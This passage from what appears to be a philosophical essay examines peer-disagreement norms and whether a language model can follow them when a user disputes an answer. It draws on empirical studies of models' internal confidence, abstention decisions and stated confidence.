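Cohen doubts that recognition can give Ana the advantage over Ben that Kelly claims. If recognising something means knowing it, then Ana knew before she met Ben that 0.2 was the right response. Cohen thinks she plainly does not know it afterwards, because if she did, she could ignore Ben altogether, and Kelly says she may not. She may therefore lose this advantage when she meets Ben, which is when she needs it. Kelly could claim only that she still has more justification than Ben, though no longer enough for knowledge. He would then have to explain where the extra justification comes from if she no longer recognises what the evidence supports.

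Even if Ana keeps some advantage, it may not justify her in favouring her own opinion. Suppose I have better grounds for thinking that my thermometer works than you have for thinking that yours does. If I know nothing about your thermometer, I still have no reason to think that mine is better. Similarly, Ana needs grounds for thinking that 0.2 is a better response than 0.8. She could get them by considering both numbers and seeing that the evidence favours hers. But Ben could also consider both numbers and become equally sure of the opposite, and they would then have the same kind of disagreement about which response is better.

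Cohen also has a more formal argument, which can be set out in four claims:

- How far Ana should revise depends only on what her evidence supports.
- Her evidence does not bear on whether Ben's 0.8 is a rational response to what they both know.
- If Ben's response was rational as well as hers, she should split the difference.
- If Ben's response was irrational, she should not split the difference.

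These claims cannot all be true, because the last two make Ana's revision depend on something her evidence does not bear on. Cohen rejects the last claim, which is Kelly's. Kelly would presumably reject the second, since he thinks the evidence itself can show Ana what it supports. He also has reason to reject the third, since he thinks two people whose confidence differs slightly need not revise it if each recognises the other's as reasonable.

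Cohen defends the third claim by appealing to accuracy. Two different degrees of confidence in the same claim can be equally rational, but one of them must be closer to the truth. He says that since neither peer has reason to think hers is the closer one, each has reason to move towards the other. This is not decisive either. On one standard measure, the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a confidence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsity as 0. Someone who is 0.7 confident expects a penalty of 0.21 if she stays there and 0.2125 if she moves to 0.65, so by her own estimate she does best to stay. She has a reason to move only if she has already stopped trusting that estimate more than her peer's.

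The "almost" in Cohen's title concerns people like Ben. Cohen is confident that Ana should move from 0.2 to 0.5, but less sure what Ben should do, since all of Ben's evidence, including Ana's opinion, seems to support 0.2. If it does, and both revise rationally, Ben will end up with the confidence that their original evidence supports and Ana will not. Cohen explains that this is because the meeting gave Ana misleading evidence but did not give Ben any. He also suggests how 0.5 could still be right for both. If Ben has good reason to think he is generally rational, the fact that he arrived at 0.8 is some evidence for 0.8, and it partly offsets Ana's opinion. Christensen disagrees, because someone who works out a sum and gets 43 should not become more confident in 43 by reflecting that she got it.

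Cohen admits that if Ben should move to 0.2, he is in no position to know that he should. So Kelly's opponents may also need norms that people cannot always tell they are following, at least for people who have already made a mistake.

### Independence and its critics

Christensen's Independence principle deals with the similarity between Ana and Ben by barring each from using the disputed reasoning to discount the other. Cohen's rationale is that the peer's dissent calls that reasoning into question, so it would be irrational to use it to dismiss the dissent. Anyone allowed to do this could dismiss any number of peers, or even a roomful of experts, by repeating her own argument and concluding that they were all wrong.

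Adam Elga makes a related complaint about views that let people favour their own judgement. Suppose that whenever you and a friend disagree, you are entitled to be 70% confident that the friend is mistaken. After enough disagreements, you could conclude that you have the better record without having checked any of the answers. Kelly agrees that this would be absurd but denies that his view allows it. On the total-evidence view, no fixed percentage applies to every disagreement, and in some you should think that you are probably the one who is wrong.

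Kelly thinks that disagreements can sometimes show that someone is not a peer. In his example, a member of a seminar seems sensible at the first meeting, then defends one weak argument after another for the rest of the term. It can be reasonable to think less of his judgement, even though your only grounds are the questions you disagree about. Independence appears to forbid this. But Kelly says that whether it is reasonable depends on whether the arguments really were weak or you were too dogmatic to appreciate them, and the two cases can seem the same to you. His case against Independence is therefore only as strong as his claim that such facts matter even when you cannot detect them.

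Michael Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), supports the right-reasons view with an argument about akrasia, which in epistemology means having an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Titelbaum assumes that akrasia is never rational. Suppose that a detective's situation requires her to believe that the butler is guilty. If it also permitted her to believe that rationality forbids this conclusion, she could rationally hold both beliefs. Holding both would be akratic, so her situation cannot permit the mistaken belief about what rationality requires.

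To apply this to disagreement, Titelbaum needs a more general claim, because a colleague's dissent changes the detective's situation. He argues that it is never rational to be mistaken about what any situation requires, including the one she was in before the colleague spoke. If she judged the evidence correctly then, no amount of dissent can make it rational for her to decide that she misjudged it. A conciliationist can reply that perhaps the dissent makes it rational for her both to doubt her earlier reasoning and to become less sure about the butler, so that she is never akratic. Titelbaum also holds that thinkers can in principle work out by reflection what rationality requires of them, and that testimony cannot take away their justification for believing it. This is a stronger claim about access than Kelly's, although it concerns what thinkers could work out, not what they do.

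Brian Weatherson reaches a similar position with no such commitment. In *Normative Externalism* (2019) he argues that what matters is whether people meet the correct standards for belief and action, not whether they meet their own. Someone may respond properly to her evidence while having good reason to think she has not, and Weatherson allows that she can then be rational despite being akratic. He also worries about a regress. If Ana may not rely on her reasoning until she has checked it, she may not rely on the check until she has checked that too. On his approach, Ben's feeling as certain as Ana is no objection to treating them differently, because the standard doesn't depend on what either of them can tell.

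Han van Wietmarschen, in *Peer Disagreement, Evidence, and Well-Groundedness* (2013), thinks both sides are partly right because they answer different questions. One is what the evidence supports, and the other is whether a person's belief is well grounded, which also depends on how she holds it. This is the distinction between propositional and doxastic justification that separated the two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not. Van Wietmarschen argues that when a peer disagrees with Ana, her evidence can support her conclusion as well as it did before. But the disagreement gives her reason to distrust the reasoning that led her to that conclusion, so her belief can no longer be well grounded.

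This account explains why both Kelly's example of Ana and Ben and the thermometer comparison can seem convincing. Ben's dissent does not change the evidence, but it may affect Ana's ability to rely on her reading of it. The account also creates a problem for a norm that permits holding firm. Anyone who asks whether to keep a belief wants to know whether she would be justified in holding it, and on this account she often would not be after a peer disagrees, even when the evidence supports her belief.

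### What the view demands of a believer

Kelly's view always requires that the evidence support the belief and that the believer be aware of that evidence, so facts she has never encountered do not count. He therefore objects to being classed as an externalist, although the quality of her response to the evidence matters whether or not she can tell how good it is. It is unclear whether she must also see that the evidence supports her belief. His footnote and Weatherson's position suggest that she need not, but his main reply to the thermometer comparison suggests that she must, or at least that people who may hold firm normally do see it.

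The awareness requirement already causes difficulty for a language model. Kelly describes two people who add up ten three-digit numbers read aloud, keeping only a running total. They have been equally accurate in the past, but this time one gets 5,863 and the other 5,883. Kelly says that they should split the difference, even though one of them may have added perfectly, because they no longer have the numbers and their only remaining evidence is the two totals. If they could go through a written list together and still disagreed, the one whose addition was sound could be fairly confident.

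A model that recalls 1911 from training but cannot consult the pages it learned from is in much the same position as someone who has kept only the total. It might recall related facts, such as that the second prize was for chemistry, but these come from the same training and few of them bear on the year. Unless training itself can count as evidence that the model still has, the model has little first-order evidence to weigh against the user's opinion under Kelly's norm. A biography pasted into the conversation would provide such evidence, as the written list does.

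A user who gives no reasons creates a further problem. Kelly says that if one regards another person as equally reliable but has no idea how he reached his opinion, one should treat the two opinions even-handedly until one learns more. So if the user who says "that's wrong" is a peer, a model that merely recalls the date is no more entitled to hold firm on the total-evidence view than on the equal-weight view. To hold firm, the model would need a reason to think the user less reliable than itself. On Worsnip's view, it could also consider how well founded each estimate of reliability is, and an estimate for an unknown user is based on very little evidence. But this helps only if the model has a well-founded estimate of its own reliability.

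The two readings of Kelly have different implications when the biography is in the conversation. If the evidence need only support the belief, a model that answers 1911 because of what the biography says may keep most of its confidence, even if it cannot tell whether it has read the page correctly. If the model must also recognise that support, something in it has to distinguish a page that establishes the date from one that merely mentions it, and must still do so after the user objects.

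## Whether a norm must be one you can tell you are following

According to premise (2), an agent can follow a norm only if it can tell whether the norm's condition holds. This supports the more demanding reading of Kelly. The premise is intuitive because an instruction seems useless to someone who cannot tell when it applies. But people appear to follow many norms without checking their conditions, and Timothy Williamson has argued that almost any condition, including being justified, can hold even when the thinker cannot know that it does.

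### Conforming, following and being excused

Someone conforms to a norm when she does what it requires, for whatever reason. The nurse who cannot check for penicillin allergies conforms to her instructions whenever she gives the drug to a patient who happens not to be allergic. She follows her instructions only if she gives the drug because the patient is not allergic. If a patient's notes wrongly show no allergy, she may break her instructions without deserving blame.

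In *Rescuing a Traditional Argument for Internalism*, McAllister calls following a norm "complying" and illustrates it with an example from John Pollock. A learner may look up the rules of the road in a manual, but an experienced driver sees brake lights ahead and brakes, without consulting the rule or even thinking about the fact that she sees the lights. She is still following the rule, because she brakes because she sees them. McAllister distinguishes this from a reflex, where the trigger causes the action but isn't the person's reason for it.

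The driver is a problem for premise (2), because she follows a rule without first judging that its condition holds. A defender could point out that she would know the lights were on if asked, but this ability plays no part in her braking. Unlike the nurse, she responds to the condition itself.

McAllister adds that the condition must be able to cause the response directly. A man believes that his laundry is done because he heard the dryer go off. If it goes off and he doesn't hear it, he won't form the belief, so he can reliably follow a norm about what he hears but not one about the dryer. McAllister uses this to defend a form of internalism that requires no ability to reflect on one's own mental states. With the right dispositions, a thinker would always believe as she should, even if a demon were feeding her false experiences.

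Kelly's norm is harder to fit into this account. Its condition is that the evidence supports the belief, but a thinker can respond to the evidence without responding to how strongly it supports anything. For example, a juror might find fingerprints convincing because they make guilt likely, or because the prosecutor showed them on a large screen. She follows Kelly's norm only in the first case, but she may not be able to tell which case she is in.

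### The warming morning

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues against the idea that people can always tell what is going on in their own minds. Someone who held that idea might accept that norms about drugs and dryers have conditions people cannot always detect, but think that norms about belief are different. Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is always in a position to know that she is. Having hands is not luminous, because a person who is blind and paralysed might have hands and be unable to find out. Feeling cold seems much more likely to be luminous.

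In Williamson's example, a woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends as closely as she can to whether she feels cold. The following claims then conflict:

- At dawn she feels cold.
- Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
- If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
- At noon she does not feel cold.

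If she feels cold at dawn, the second claim implies that she knows it, and the third then implies that she feels cold a millisecond later. The same reasoning applies to each later moment. If dawn is at six, 21.6 million such steps lead to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which is false. The first and last claims describe the case, and Williamson rejects the second. It would be true if feeling cold were luminous, because she is attending so closely that she knows whatever she is in a position to know.

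The third claim resembles the premise of an old paradox, that losing one hair never makes a man bald. That premise sounds undeniable but leads to a false conclusion, so Berker warns in *Luminosity Regained* (2008) against accepting Williamson's claim merely because it seems obvious. Williamson supports it with a requirement called safety, which says that you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong about it. Srinivasan gives an example in *Are We Luminous?* (2013). You look out of the window and correctly believe that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows a film of rain. You would have believed the same if the rain had just stopped, so you don't know that it is raining. Similarly, in the last millisecond in which the woman feels cold, she could easily have had the very slightly warmer sensation that no longer counts as cold and still believed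 that she felt cold.

Berker objects that the woman might stop believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold. She would then have no false belief, and safety prevents someone from knowing a truth only if she could easily have held a false belief. People who think that feelings are luminous may well hold that this is what happens. On their view, someone who has reflected as carefully as possible cannot feel cold without believing that she does, or believe it without feeling cold, because the feeling and the belief are partly the same thing. Berker argues that Williamson assumes there is no such connection, and so assumes what he needed to show.

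Srinivasan has two replies. If there is no such connection, she thinks the third claim follows from safety and the fact that people tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot of marbles would be disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. Likewise, in the first millisecond after the feeling ends, the woman is disposed to go on believing that she feels cold. Even if by luck she stops believing it, she could easily have continued, which is enough to make her belief a millisecond earlier unsafe.

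The other reply is to grant Berker the connection and appeal to degrees of confidence. Suppose that belief requires a confidence of 0.9, and that the woman's confidence that she feels cold drops from 0.900 to 0.899 in the millisecond when that stops being true. She then has no false belief, but she is almost as confident that she feels cold as she was when she did. Srinivasan thinks that misplaced confidence in such a similar case also prevents knowledge. Cohen has objected that this stricter requirement doesn't follow from the original one about belief. Srinivasan agrees, but finds the stricter requirement plausible in its own right.

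This second reply is less convincing. If the woman's confidence falls exactly in step with her sensation, 0.899 might be the right confidence to have in a condition that has only just stopped holding. She would then have made no mistake that could count against what she knew a moment earlier. Berker's objection therefore keeps some force when applied to feelings.

### From feeling cold to being justified

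The same argument applies to anything that can change gradually, including justification, on which the norms of disagreement depend. Imagine a thousand photocopies of the biography's page on Curie's second prize, each slightly fainter than the one before. A reader who didn't already know the date would be justified in believing that it was 1911 from the first copy, but not from the last, which shows only grey smudges. So there must be a last copy that justifies the belief. The reader would be disposed to think that the next copy justifies it too, and she would be wrong. By Williamson's reasoning, she is therefore not in a position to know that the last good copy justifies her belief, even though it does.

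Berker thinks that after ideal reflection, beliefs about what is rational may also have to match the facts. This is harder to accept for justification than for feeling cold. Ben, in Kelly's example, can go over the evidence as often as he likes and still misjudge it. Ideal reflection might correct him, but no one reflects ideally, and a norm has to be one that actual people can use.

If Williamson is right, only trivial conditions are luminous, such as existing, which is true of anyone who considers it. So no interesting norm is transparent. Premise (2) is then false if it means that an agent can follow a norm only if it could detect the norm's condition in every possible case, because nobody could follow any interesting norm on that reading.

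But premise (2) could mean that an agent can follow a norm on a given occasion only if it can tell then whether the norm's condition holds. Williamson's argument does not refute this weaker version. At dawn the woman is freezing and knows it, so she can follow a rule to put on a coat when she feels cold. She has trouble telling whether she feels cold only near the point where the feeling ends. Premise (3), by contrast, implies that a language model never knows whether its confidence is justified. Rejecting the weaker version requires cases like that of the driver, who follows a rule without judging that its condition holds.

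Norms about the thinker's own mind also cause trouble for both versions. According to *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology* (Littlejohn 2018), both sides accept that whether a thinker meets some norms depends only on her own attitudes. One example is a norm requiring her degrees of confidence to be probabilistically coherent. Yet no thinker can tell by reflection whether all of her many degrees of confidence are coherent.

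### The knowledge disagreement norm

In *Disagreement Without Transparency*, Hawthorne and Srinivasan (2013) apply this line of thought to disagreement. They work within knowledge-first epistemology, which takes knowledge as basic and explains justification and evidence in terms of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists the best-known knowledge norms, which permit asserting, acting on or believing something only if one knows it.

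Their knowledge disagreement norm concerns a thinker who believes a claim and meets someone who believes that it is false. It has three clauses:

- She ought to trust the other person and change her mind if and only if doing so would give her knowledge that the claim is false.
- She ought to dismiss the other person and keep her belief if and only if keeping it would leave her knowing that the claim is true.
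- In all other cases, she ought to suspend judgement.

The first two clauses do not conflict, because nobody can know something false and the claim cannot be both true and false. It also does not matter whether the two people are peers, so following the norm does not require estimating how reliable an unknown user is.

These examples assume that a model can know things. If the model knows that Curie won her second prize in 1911, and would still know it if it kept its answer, it ought to dismiss a user who says "that's wrong". If it gives the wrong birthplace for a user's grandmother and the user corrects it, it ought to trust the user. The case of Jan Nowak, the obscure chemist, falls under the third clause. The model's answer that he was born in Warsaw is true only by luck, so keeping it would not be knowledge. If the user replies that Nowak was born in Kraków, the user is mistaken, so trusting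 the user would not give the model knowledge either. The model should therefore suspend judgement, even though its answer was correct.

The second clause also makes it a mistake to give up something one knows. The usual knowledge norm of belief only forbids believing what one does not know. Ichikawa (2022), in *You Ought to Have Known*, points out that the usual norm cannot explain what is wrong with suspending judgement when one ought to believe. A model that withdrew every answer as soon as a user objected would never violate the usual norm by withdrawing, but it would violate the second clause whenever it withdrew something it knew.

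### Knowing without being able to tell

Lena learned from a good teacher that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911. She also remembers that Amundsen reached the South Pole in 1911, and she suspects she may have mixed up the two dates. Her friend Tom, who is as good at history as she is, says the prize was in 1912. Many philosophers would say that Lena no longer knows the date, because Tom's disagreement and her own suspicion give her reason to doubt her memory. If they are right, the norm requires her to suspend judgement.

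But suppose her knowledge survives. The norm then requires her to dismiss Tom, but she cannot tell that it does, because for all she can tell, her memory of 1911 comes from Amundsen. If she holds firm out of stubbornness, she conforms to the norm without following it, but if she does so because of what her teacher taught her, she may be following it, much as the driver follows the rule about brake lights. If she suspended judgement, she would violate the norm, but hardly anyone would blame her. Tom ought to change his mind, because he would learn from trusting Lena that the prize was not in 1912, but he cannot tell that he ought to either.

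Could Lena know the date without being able to tell that she knows it? *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, by Goldstein and Hawthorne, argues against the principle that whoever knows something also knows that she knows it. Their character Dudley says that he knows he has hands, but that he does not know that he knows that he knows, and so on through a hundred levels of knowledge. He believes what he says, and he never believes anything he knows to be false, so he does not know that he has all hundred levels. By the principle, he would then not know that he has hands, but he does. This shows that someone can reach some level of knowledge without reaching the next, but not that someone like Lena can know something without knowing that she knows it. Williamson's argument is more useful for that.

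Hawthorne and Srinivasan do not think a better norm would avoid the problem. They call the hope for a principled, general and intuitively satisfying answer "a vain hope". Suppose we tell Lena to hold firm if she probably knows the date, or if it seems to her on reflection that she knows it. Either condition can fade gradually, so in some cases it will hold but she will be unable to tell that it does. The equal-weight view has the same difficulty, because a thinker can average two opinions only if she knows how confident she is and how reliable she takes the other person to be.

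This shows that every norm will sometimes fail to guide, but some may fail much more often than others. Lena can usually tell roughly how confident she is, even when she cannot tell whether she knows. Faria (2022), in *Gnostic Disagreement Norms*, also works within knowledge-first epistemology, and he thinks that norms can be more or less informative even if none is perfectly so. He concludes that knowledge should be the standard for evaluating beliefs but not the instruction that thinkers try to follow. In his analogy, a good school is safe, so the school board ought to hire safety monitors, but the school can still be unsafe if the monitors it hires are negligent. Faria proposes that holding firm in a disagreement is good if and only if the thinker knows, but that she ought to hold firm if and only if she believes the claim through good cognitive dispositions, meaning ones that tend to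 produce knowledge in normal circumstances.

### The case for requiring access

Internalists can object that this doesn't answer Lena's question. She wanted to know what to do about Tom, and "hold firm if you know" doesn't help someone who is wondering whether she knows. Berker describes the intuition that being rational seems to mean doing the best one can with what one has. If a belief could be irrational because of something the thinker could never have found by reflection, "irrational" would seem to have lost its usual meaning.

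Declan Smithies, who has developed one of the fullest defences of access, holds that anyone who has justification to believe something also has justification to believe that she has it. Part of his case is that it seems irrational to think "it is raining, but I have no justification for believing that it is". If someone could have justification for both halves, the thought could be rational. Titelbaum's argument for the right-reasons view relies on a similar assumption.

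Smithies answers Williamson by separating a person's justification from her ability to use it. In the last millisecond that the woman feels cold, her sensation gives her justification to believe that she feels cold. She fails to know it only because she cannot tell that sensation from the next one. A being in the same state who could tell all such sensations apart would know it.

This may save the idea that justification is always accessible in principle, but it does not support premise (2), which concerns what the agent can tell. On Smithies's view, a thinker can have full justification to believe that her belief is justified and still be unable to use it. Similarly, if a language model's answer 1911 were justified, the model might also have justification to believe that the answer is justified, even if it could not use that justification.

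Carmichael, in *A New Problem for Internalism*, argues that even a much weaker access principle leads to an absurd result. Suppose that while looking at a tree you suspend judgement about whether it is there, but learn by reflection that you are justified in believing that it is. You then form the belief on that basis, without relying on what you see. You would now know by reflection alone that there is a tree outside, which nobody can know in that way. The argument depends on the claim that knowing you have justification for a belief can itself justify the belief. Carmichael compares this to learning that a neighbour is justified in believing that there is a rabbit in his yard, which gives you some reason to believe it too, even if you do not know what justifies him. But in the tree case, unlike the neighbour's, you learn only about a justification you already have, so an internalist could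 say that your belief still depends on the experience of seeing the tree.

Externalists usually say that someone like Lena, if she suspends judgement, violates the norm but has an excuse. Internalists also object that this concedes their point. We excuse a driver who has a seizure at the wheel, but the excuse implies nothing good about how she drove. Lena did better, because she took seriously a real reason to doubt her memory. If she responded as a sensible person should, she must have met some norm, and that norm is the one she was asking about.

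Faria in effect agrees that an excuse is not enough. He imagines a disagreement between two people whose experiences are all deceptive, one of whom reasons well and the other badly. Neither knows anything about the matter, so a knowledge norm alone would require both to give up their beliefs. Faria thinks the careful reasoner should hold firm and deserves praise for it, which is partly why he adds a separate norm about dispositions.

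The norm Lena has met need not be transparent, even though internalists are right that she needs something better than an excuse. How reasonable it was to doubt her memory is also a matter of degree, and she could be wrong about it. Srinivasan concludes in a later paper, which McAllister quotes, that people can blamelessly violate any norm if they lack privileged access to their own minds. We will therefore need some excuses whichever norm we adopt. In *Evidence*, Dorst suggests how a norm can still guide people who are unsure whether they meet it. He argues that taking peer disagreement seriously means that evidence must sometimes leave a thinker unsure what it supports, but that she should always be disposed to treat it as a guide. Similarly, someone who is unsure whether an old map is accurate may still find her way better with it than without it.

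### An agent whose access is always poor

If people also lack perfect access, they differ from language models only in degree, though the difference may still be very large. For a small part of one morning, the woman in Williamson's example cannot tell whether she feels cold. If premise (3) is true, a model can never tell whether its confidence in an answer is justified. Someone can follow a norm despite occasionally being unable to tell whether they are following it, but this doesn't show that a model could follow a norm if it could never tell.

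Small children are a closer comparison. Carmichael reports William Alston's worry that access requirements would implausibly deny justified beliefs to children and animals, who cannot reflect in this way. Suppose a three-year-old saw the cat go under the bed, and her brother says it is in the garden. She does not know what justification is and could not assess her own. Yet it seems right for her to insist that the cat is under the bed, and she can do so because she saw it go there. A norm can therefore apply to an agent with poor access, and the agent can follow it if what the agent does depends on the condition the norm mentions.

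This dependence comes in degrees. Suppose that users object to 100 of a model's well-supported answers and to 100 that are merely fluent. If the model defends 90 of the supported answers and 85 of the fluent ones, its firmness has little to do with support, and even in the 90 good cases it mostly conforms to the norm without following it. If it defends 90 of the supported answers and 20 of the fluent ones, it would be natural to say that it follows the norm imperfectly, provided that the difference in support causes the difference in firmness. There is no obvious cut-off between conforming to the norm and following it.

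Faria discusses an agent with no good dispositions to rely on. Ben (not Kelly's Ben) is a farmer in an isolated community who wants to know when to sow his crops. Following local tradition, he sacrifices a goat, buries it, waits for rain and returns to the burial place to see whether the sun is shining again. Faria first says that Ben violates the norm on dispositions but is blameless, then suggests that the norm applies only where people can develop good dispositions. On the first view, Ben believes badly and someone should teach him a better method, whereas on the second nothing has gone wrong. The first view is better for a language model, because a model that cannot tell supported answers from fluent ones still gives users bad answers, whether or not it makes sense to blame the model.

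An evaluative norm only sets a standard for what is good, so it does not depend on access. One of Faria's examples is that a good knife is sharp, and nobody expects the knife to follow that standard. Similarly, we can assess whether a model was right to stand by a date even if the model could never have assessed this itself. Some instructions also require less access than Kelly's norm does. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion propose that a thinker who faces disagreement should improve the epistemic properties of her attitude or hold steadfast. A model with a search tool could often improve those properties by looking up the date whenever a user objects, without judging how good its original grounds were. A model without one would have to rely on what it already has.

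For such a model, we can defend only a weaker form of premise (2), that an agent can follow a norm only if something in it responds to the norm's condition. The argument then needs the version of premise (3) that applied to models without beliefs, namely that no internal difference between supported and merely fluent answers can control what the model does. Showing that a model cannot report whether its confidence is justified is not enough, since the three-year-old cannot do that either.

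## Internal uncertainty and stated confidence in language models

Premise (3) is about the difference between supported and merely fluent answers, but researchers have mostly looked for differences between right and wrong ones. They can check whether an answer is right against an answer key, but have no comparable way to check whether it was well supported.

Their experiments address three questions: what information about its own errors a model contains, what it uses in deciding what to do, and what affects its stated confidence, which is the confidence it expresses in words or numbers when asked. A model may contain information about its errors that it neither acts on nor reports. Similarly, a doctor might feel uneasy about a diagnosis that is in fact wrong, but order no further tests and tell the patient that she is certain of it. A model like this would not count against premise (3),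 but a model that acted on such information without being able to report it would, as long as whether an answer is right or wrong is a fair guide to whether it is supported or just fluent.

### What a model contains

At each step, a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a formula converts these scores into output probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of an answer token such as "1911" is a candidate for an internal confidence signal, meaning a quantity in a model's activations or output probabilities that predicts whether its answer is correct, but it also depends on wording. A model might put nearly all its probability on replies that give 1911 as the year, yet divide that probability between replies that begin with "1911" and replies that begin with "She".

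A signal can be judged by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of being correct at that confidence. Discrimination is how well the signal separates correct from incorrect answers. A model that is correct 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't discriminate at all. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

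This research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models whether their own answers were true. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared that method with output probabilities and with probes, small programs that decode information from a model's activations. They had four small models (Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with and without instruction tuning) answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, then trained probes to predict which answers were wrong.

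The probes worked best on the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, discrimination on three of the datasets was as follows, with each method applied to those tokens:

| Method | Trivia | Whom a pronoun refers to | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
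| Lowest output score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On the pronoun questions, asking the model was worse than guessing, while the probe had a 92% chance of rating a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which were trained on answers already marked right or wrong, while the model was given no such answers when asked. But a simple probe doesn't store trivia, so the information it detects must be in the model's activations.

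In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one that the probe rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points, and helped most on questions where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. So a model can contain information that would improve its answers but not use it.

The probes were much less useful outside the dataset they were trained on. When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets, most results were above 0.5, but they counted a probe as successful even if its signal was reversed on the new data. The results were also rarely better than those from output scores alone. Transfer worked mainly between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This suggests that a model has several signals of whether it is right, each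 tied to a kind of task, and no general one that it could use.

Probes also detect some errors better than others. Their discrimination was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These consistent errors matter most when a user objects, because a model would repeat them if it tried again.

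### What a model uses

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its choice between answering and abstaining. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Their main results are for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, and they repeated most of the experiment on a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma 3 27B. They excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

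In phase 1, the models had to choose one of four options. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions. The experimenters recorded the output probability of each chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They chose the constant on a separate set of questions so that confidence would match accuracy. This improves calibration but doesn't change discrimination. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. If two options have logits 4.1 apart, the raw probability of the favourite is 98%, but after scaling it is 73%.

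Phase 2 used the same questions but added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in phase 1, when it could not abstain, predicted which questions it would abstain on. This effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its subject and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which the experimenters call its implicit threshold. Around that point, abstention became gradually less likely as confidence rose, falling about 12 percentage points for each extra 10 points of confidence.

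GPT-4o did not use its confidence very efficiently, though. Abstaining on more than half of the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only to 69.1%. Its confidence had a discrimination of 0.90 on the separate set of questions. If that held for the main set, GPT-4o would have been right more than 80% of the time had it answered only the 434 questions on which it was most confident.

Phase 3 used activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs to see what they cause. The experimenters took the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was not. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference reflected confidence rather than accuracy. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% under the strongest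 steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

A mediation analysis, which estimates how much each of several mechanisms contributes to an effect, attributed 67.1% of this change to confidence moving between the abstention option and the real answers. It attributed another 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

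These shares are weaker evidence than they look. "Confidence in abstaining" is the scaled probability that Gemma will output the number 5, and Gemma always outputs the most probable number, so the route that accounts for two thirds of the effect is nearly the same as the effect itself. The steering direction also came from questions chosen by the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in abstaining, so steering Gemma along it may have changed its tendency to output 5 without changing any assessment of the answer. Phase 2 avoids this problem because its confidence measure came from a task with no option to abstain, but it shows only a correlation.

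In phase 4, the experimenters told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o responded to the threshold and to its own confidence about equally strongly, but it abstained too often. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma barely reacted to the original instructions, so the experimenters tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. Whether a model acts on its confidence can therefore depend on the wording of the instructions.

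Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate step, to rate its phase 1 answer on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well than the scaled probabilities did. Yet it helped predict abstention in all four models even after the analysis controlled for those probabilities. The two measures correlated only loosely, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The decision to abstain seems to draw on something that also shapes stated confidence and that output probabilities only partly capture.

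In Gemma, a probe could predict both confidence measures from the activations just before the answer. The same activations distinguished right from wrong answers only weakly, with a discrimination of 0.59, and their information about correctness did not help predict abstention beyond what the two confidence measures already predicted. Gemma therefore abstained on the basis of its confidence, which was a poor guide to whether its answers were right.

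### When stated confidence does not guide decisions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached a less favourable result. They told models that a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and abstaining would score zero. If a model's probability of being right is c, answering has an expected score of

c − (1 − c)λ

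which is at least zero only when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 it needs 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it needs 99%.

Varying the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, models kept answering nearly every question. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, so it should usually have abstained once the penalty was above about 2. At penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little.

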